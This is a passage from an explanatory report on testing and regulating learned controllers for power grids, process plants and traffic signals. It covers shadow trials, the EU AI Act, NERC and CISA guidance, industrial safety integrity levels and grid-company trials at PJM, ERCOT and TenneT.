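In shadow operation, a controller receives live data and proposes actions, but people or existing software keep running the system. Engineers compare its proposals with what the operators do. Tesla has proposed a version for cars that finds unusual situations by looking for differences between how the human drives and how the software would. Liu and Feng note that the published literature gives no details of how it works.

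A shadow trial can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as late measurements, mislabelled breakers or a maintenance plan that never reaches the controller. It also shows how often the controller would interrupt operators with needless proposals. If a dispatcher splits a substation, engineers can ask for the reason that same day, which they can't do with an old archive.

In some trials, the controller proposes actions while operators make the decisions. Agreement with the operators does not show how the controller would perform if it were in charge, because the trial never exposes it to the results of its own mistakes. When the two disagree, only the operator's action has a real outcome, so engineers have to simulate the controller's proposal to find out whether it was worse, better or just different.

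Shadow operation also covers only what happens during the trial. A contingency that occurs once every five years has an 82% chance of not occurring in a one-year trial. In the earlier example of 200 contingencies that each happen on one day in 2,000, a one-year trial would miss about 167 on average. Engineers can partly fill this gap by copying live snapshots into a simulator, tripping lines there and testing the controller's response. This tests faults under the real grid's current conditions, but the outcome still comes from a simulator.

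## What do regulators and operators require before deployment?

None of the laws, standards and official guidance below sets a minimum success rate for a learned grid, plant or traffic controller during rare failures. The EU's AI Act will require testing from December 2027, but providers will choose their own pass marks, and the Act may not cover a controller that only advises people. Industrial safety standards set numerical limits on failure, but mainly for the shutdown systems around a controller. Guidance from US and allied agencies is voluntary. The grid companies PJM, ERCOT, TenneT and RTE have described their AI projects, but none reports letting a controller trained by imitation act on the grid without a person's approval.

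### Which controllers does EU law cover?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some AI systems and places its strictest remaining requirements on those it calls "high-risk". These include AI for use as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In those sectors, the Act's testing rules therefore apply to a learned controller only if it counts as a safety component.

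The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the EU's definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

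Suppose a grid company buys a controller to reduce the cost of congestion. The provider defines the controller's intended purpose and will probably describe it as an efficiency tool. But if a wrong switching action could cut power to a hospital, the controller's failure would endanger health, so on a plain reading it would still be a safety component.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, set a narrower test. An AI system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure through one of six functions: detecting danger, detecting urgent maintenance needs, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing its consequences, or supervising another system that performs a safety function. The national government must also have designated the company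 using the system as critical, so the same controller can be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

The draft includes these examples:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals | No |
| Senses pressure in a water network | Yes |
| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
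| Detects grid anomalies for a human operator to check | No |
| Warns the grid control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart because in both, the AI finds unusual data and a person decides what to do.

The draft's electricity examples don't include a controller that switches lines or changes generation by itself. Such a controller would probably be high-risk if its provider intends it to relieve overloaded lines. An overloaded line can overheat and be damaged, and limiting damage by adjusting how the infrastructure runs is one of the six functions.

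A controller that proposes switching actions to a dispatcher is harder to classify. The Commission's general rule is that human involvement does not change a system's class. But the Commission excludes the outage warning partly because the AI doesn't act by itself, and because a false warning causes no outage. This argument is weak for a controller that gives advice during a fault, because it covers false alarms but not missed outages or wrong proposals that the dispatcher accepts. If a dispatcher has two minutes to decide and follows bad advice to open a line, customers lose power even though a person gave the order.

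The European Commission also wants providers to consider whether a separate backup could prevent the damage. Protective relays guard a grid's lines and not its customers' supply, although a grid controller's provider might argue that they are such a backup.

A high-risk controller would stay high-risk even with a learned runtime check added. The Commission treats several AI systems that jointly shape a decision as one system, and an AI system that supervises a safety function is itself high-risk.

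The Commission's draft does not settle any of these questions. Its opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Many process plants fall outside this part of the EU AI Act. It covers waterworks and gas-processing plants, but not oil refineries or makers of chemicals such as formaldehyde. It also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production. A controller that is part of a machine may instead come under the EU's machinery rules. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, such products now need to meet only those rules, not the AI Act's as well. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules.

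### What will providers have to show?

Four of the Act's duties for high-risk systems bear on rare failures:

- Article 9 requires providers to test a system before they sell it or put it into service. They must set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, and these must suit the system's purpose.
- Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete as possible for that purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data.
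- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both its own and those in its surroundings. Providers can use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this.

None of these duties refers to rare events. A provider could set a threshold of 99.9% agreement with the expert on a year of ordinary data, and the controller from the earlier example, which got every emergency wrong, would pass. An authority could object that this threshold doesn't suit a safety component, but it would have to discover the problem first, because providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance.

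The Act's requirement that data be representative could work against good training if it means that outages should appear in the data only as often as they happen, which is almost never. It could also mean that the data must cover every situation the controller is meant to handle, so the 121 contingencies missing from the 1,000-day log in the earlier example would count as a gap. The second reading fits the Act better, because the Act ties its data requirements to the system's purpose. But a provider can meet it only by simulating the missing faults, which is practical mainly when the expert is software.

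Article 15 comes closest to requiring evidence on rare failures, because a line outage is clearly a fault in the controller's environment. But "as resilient as possible" sets no minimum level of resilience, so a provider whose expert program can't handle the loss of a particular line could argue that nothing better was possible.

Article 14 relies on people being able to step in when the system fails, although automation tends to erode the skills they need to do so. A company could show that its control room has a stop button and trained staff without testing whether the staff can take over during a fault.

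The amendment also delayed the starting date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws, according to a European Parliament summary. The main reason was that the technical standards for meeting these duties were not ready.

Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act will not apply to a system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installs a learned signal controller in November 2027 would have almost three years before the duties apply, and a private company could run one indefinitely without meeting them if it made no significant design changes.

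It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. Retraining an imitation-trained controller with 5,000 additional simulated outages may substantially change how it responds to the next fault, even though its documented design stays the same. Treating every retraining as a new design would discourage companies from fixing known weaknesses, but ignoring retraining would let a controller change a great deal without anyone testing it again.

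After installation, providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. These reports could eventually pool evidence on rare failures that individual companies are too small to collect. But if a dispatcher rejects a system's dangerous proposal in time, there is no disruption to report. Near misses are probably much more common than blackouts, so a template that included them would be more informative.

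### What do NERC and the security agencies recommend?

NERC, which writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, published a nonbinding white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. NERC says operators should have the final say, and AI systems should defer to them when conditions fall outside the range of the training data. It also warns about situations that occur 0.1% of the time. For a system that makes a decision every five minutes, that is about 105 decisions a year, covering just under nine hours.

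This clearly states the rare-failure problem, but it does not require anyone to measure how a controller performs in those nine hours. Deferring to the operator also depends on recognising unfamiliar states, which the detectors described earlier did well in some tests and badly in others.

NERC's mandatory standards are stricter about people. Grid companies must staff their control rooms with certified operators. If a company's grid has operating limits that guard against cascading outages, it must also use simulation to train its operators for emergencies. A similar rule for software could require a controller to handle the same simulated emergencies before it may advise an operator. That would be only a minimum, because a person who passes a few exercises can usually reason about a new one, but a neural network may not be able to.

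Security agencies in seven countries have published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, and following it is voluntary. It recommends testing in stages:

1. The company tests the AI on equipment set up for testing. Simple simulations are enough at first, because they allow quick changes.
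2. As the system matures, the company moves to more realistic tests outside live operation, including tests with real control hardware connected.
3. The AI goes into live operation for further testing only after it has done well enough in the earlier stages.

The agencies do not list the faults that a test should include, so a company could complete all three stages without simulating any line outages. They do consider it vital to understand the states in which an AI system can fail, and to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. That comparison is useful for rare faults. In the earlier example with the low threshold, the detector caught 19 dangerous states and triggered 1,051 needless handovers a year, so fewer than 2% of its handovers were justified.

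The agencies advise companies to limit how much AI controls equipment without human involvement, since problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI controls equipment directly, they suggest safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person must step in. An alternative sensor might have prevented the Nanjing accident.

CISA and its partners also want companies to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and to plan for bypassing or replacing the AI when it fails. Thresholds work best when a controller's forecasts or proposals get worse gradually, because the company can switch it off before it does any harm. In a sudden fault, the first sign of poor performance may be the wrong action itself, so the threshold has to apply to proposed actions as well as past results.

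Two of the agencies' recommendations matter particularly for imitation learning. The first is to log AI decisions under a different identity from those of human users. Engineers can then keep the controller's own actions out of later training data instead of treating them as expert demonstrations. The second is to update models continuously with new operating data. Most of that data will come from ordinary days, so an update could reduce the weight of the few emergencies in the training set. A company that follows this second recommendation should repeat its emergency tests after every update.

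The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mainly suit ordinary office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

### How do industrial safety standards treat a controller?

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants. They are technical standards and not laws, though regulators often use them as a measure of good practice. They rank a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, by its safety integrity level. For functions that act only occasionally, the level limits how often the function may fail when the plant needs it. The last column applies the rule of three to show how many faultless trials would demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence:

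| Safety integrity level | Highest average chance of failure on demand | Faultless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

These limits require evidence on rare events, because a shutdown system may go years without having to act. To meet them, engineers usually supplement trials by calculating the risk of hardware failure from the known failure rates of valves, sensors and relays. They control the risk of software errors by specifying, reviewing and testing each step of the program. A neural network has no such steps to review, and IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

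A learned controller in a process plant would normally belong to the ordinary control system, which is separate from the shutdown system. Under IEC 61511, engineers must assume that the ordinary system will have at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years, unless the company builds it to the safety standard.

Suppose a reactor's control system fails dangerously once every 11 years, driving the reactor towards excess pressure, and a level 2 shutdown system stops it in at least 99 of 100 such cases. The reactor would then exceed its safe pressure at most once in 1,100 years. If a learned controller replaced the old one and mishandled an unfamiliar state about once a year, the reactor could exceed its safe pressure as often as once in 100 years, even with the same shutdown system.

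The shutdown system therefore reduces the need for evidence about the controller but does not remove it. If the company keeps the old failure rate in its calculation, it assumes that the new controller handles rare states about as well as the old one. The new controller's record on ordinary days can't support that assumption.

This approach also suits process plants better than grids, because a plant can usually reach a safe state by shutting down, while shutting down a grid causes the blackout the controller is supposed to prevent.

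ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods but does not set requirements. One method is to have conventional software supervise an AI component and take over if necessary. ISO and IEC planned a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn such methods into requirements.

Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published non-binding joint principles for AI in September 2024. Under these principles, the care an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how independently it acts, so a network that only suggests which procedure to read during an alarm would need less evidence than one that operates the valves. The 206 simulated accidents that Lee and Kim's network learned from would be a starting point for that evidence, but a regulator would presumably also want results on accident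 types excluded from training.

### What protects traffic and aircraft?

Traffic engineers rely on the conflict monitor mentioned earlier. In the United States, the NEMA TS 2 standard for signal cabinets includes one. It checks the voltages that power the lights, not how the controller chose the signals, so it works equally well whether the controller uses a fixed plan, a rule or a neural network.

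Its guarantee covers only what the monitor measures. It requires no evidence about rare events, and the monitor will not react if a controller keeps giving green to a queue stuck behind a crash. To cover that case, a city would have to write its own requirement, such as a limit on how long any approach may wait.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for more information about the controller's data. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it expects applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the data cover those conditions completely and representatively. The paper is guidance, but the AI Act may give it more weight, because EU law now obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components.

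EASA's approach would work well for power grids. A provider might define the operating conditions as every single-line outage on a grid with 186 lines, at any level of demand recorded in the past five years. The training data would then have to include all 186 outages over that range of demand. If the expert program can't handle 20 of them, the provider would have to find a stronger expert or exclude those outages from the operating conditions. If the provider excluded them, the control room would at least know in advance when to stop using the controller.

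Like any list of scenarios, the definition can omit the condition that causes the next failure, such as an outage combined with a faulty sensor. A computer must also be able to check the definition in real time.

### What have grid companies tried?

Companies' own accounts show which AI tools they trust and for what. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes trials at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, gives its account in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors from RTE, reports on a study at TenneT.

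| Company | Tool | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads | Forecasting | In use |
| ERCOT | Detection of unusual market prices | Analysis | In use |
| PJM | Forecasts of power exchanged with neighbouring grids | Forecasting | Ended for lack of staff |
| PJM | Search for outage tickets that involve new equipment | Sorting documents | People kept the task |
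| PJM | Load-shedding plans | Advice | Tests succeeded, operators would verify each plan |
| TenneT | Substation switching by reinforcement learning | Advice | Simulation study |
| TenneT | GridOptions, which uses optimisation | Advice | In the control room |

None of these tools is an imitation-trained controller operating in closed loop. RTE has tested learned controllers mainly through its L2RPN competitions, which run in a simulator. The imitation-trained controllers for process plants and traffic described earlier also ran only in simulation.

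TenneT's study covered part of the 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands, where new solar parks will overload the lines. The controllers could change the connections at seven substations. There are about 200 ways to change one substation, 15,000 ways to change two and 600,000 ways to change three. Checking every three-substation change would take a week at one second per power-flow calculation.

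A greedy program that changed at most one substation at a time reduced the overloads on a simulated day but could not eliminate them. A controller trained by reinforcement learning eliminated them all and found several solutions that changed two or three substations. Viebahn and colleagues planned for operators to choose among solutions like these. The result shows that learning can find useful actions that a greedy search misses, but the study reports no test with a line out of service.

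They also describe a "large gap to deployment" for this kind of AI compared with its use in car-making or biotechnology. At the time, even the best L2RPN controllers failed in more than 30% of test scenarios. That failure rate would be unacceptable for a controller acting alone, but one that only advises operators could still help if they can recognise its bad proposals.

ERCOT describes real-time advice for operators as a possible rather than current use of machine learning. It says experts may hesitate to trust recommendations they can't understand, particularly where reliability is crucial. Proposals from a controller trained by imitation may look familiar to these experts, but would also come without an explanation.

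PJM ended some of its trials for practical reasons. One machine-learning program forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but nobody had time to evaluate and maintain it. Such programs need maintenance because the grid changes. Between March and May 2020, pandemic restrictions lowered PJM's average weekday peak demand by 10.4%, so patterns learned from earlier years were no longer reliable. Walter and colleagues note that a program's performance can decline gradually, which makes it difficult to decide when to retrain it or fall back on another system. A company that can't staff a forecasting program is unlikely to keep an imitation-trained controller's emergency tests up to date.

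Few outage tickets involve switching on new equipment, so searching for those tickets was also a rare-event problem. The researchers found a program that balanced false alarms and missed cases well. But each company that submitted tickets wrote them differently, so each company's tickets needed their own text processing. PJM decided that people should keep doing this critical task.

The load-shedding project came closest to the emergencies that a learned controller would face. In 2022, a derecho, a long line of severe windstorms, left 16 transmission lines or other elements out of service in the utility American Electric Power's area. PJM ordered the utility to cut off some customers before another failure could start a cascade. PJM had to guard against ten contingencies and respect several limits at once, but its tools mainly suit one contingency and one limit at a time.

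Researchers then developed a method that calculates how much load to shed to satisfy all the limits at once, and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. It does not copy operators' past decisions, so it doesn't need a log of similar storms. The method passed its validation tests, but Walter and colleagues don't state the threshold for passing. In a later internal discussion, PJM staff suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility. Walter and colleagues don't explain how an operator could check a plan for ten contingencies quickly enough in a storm, when existing tools usually handle one.
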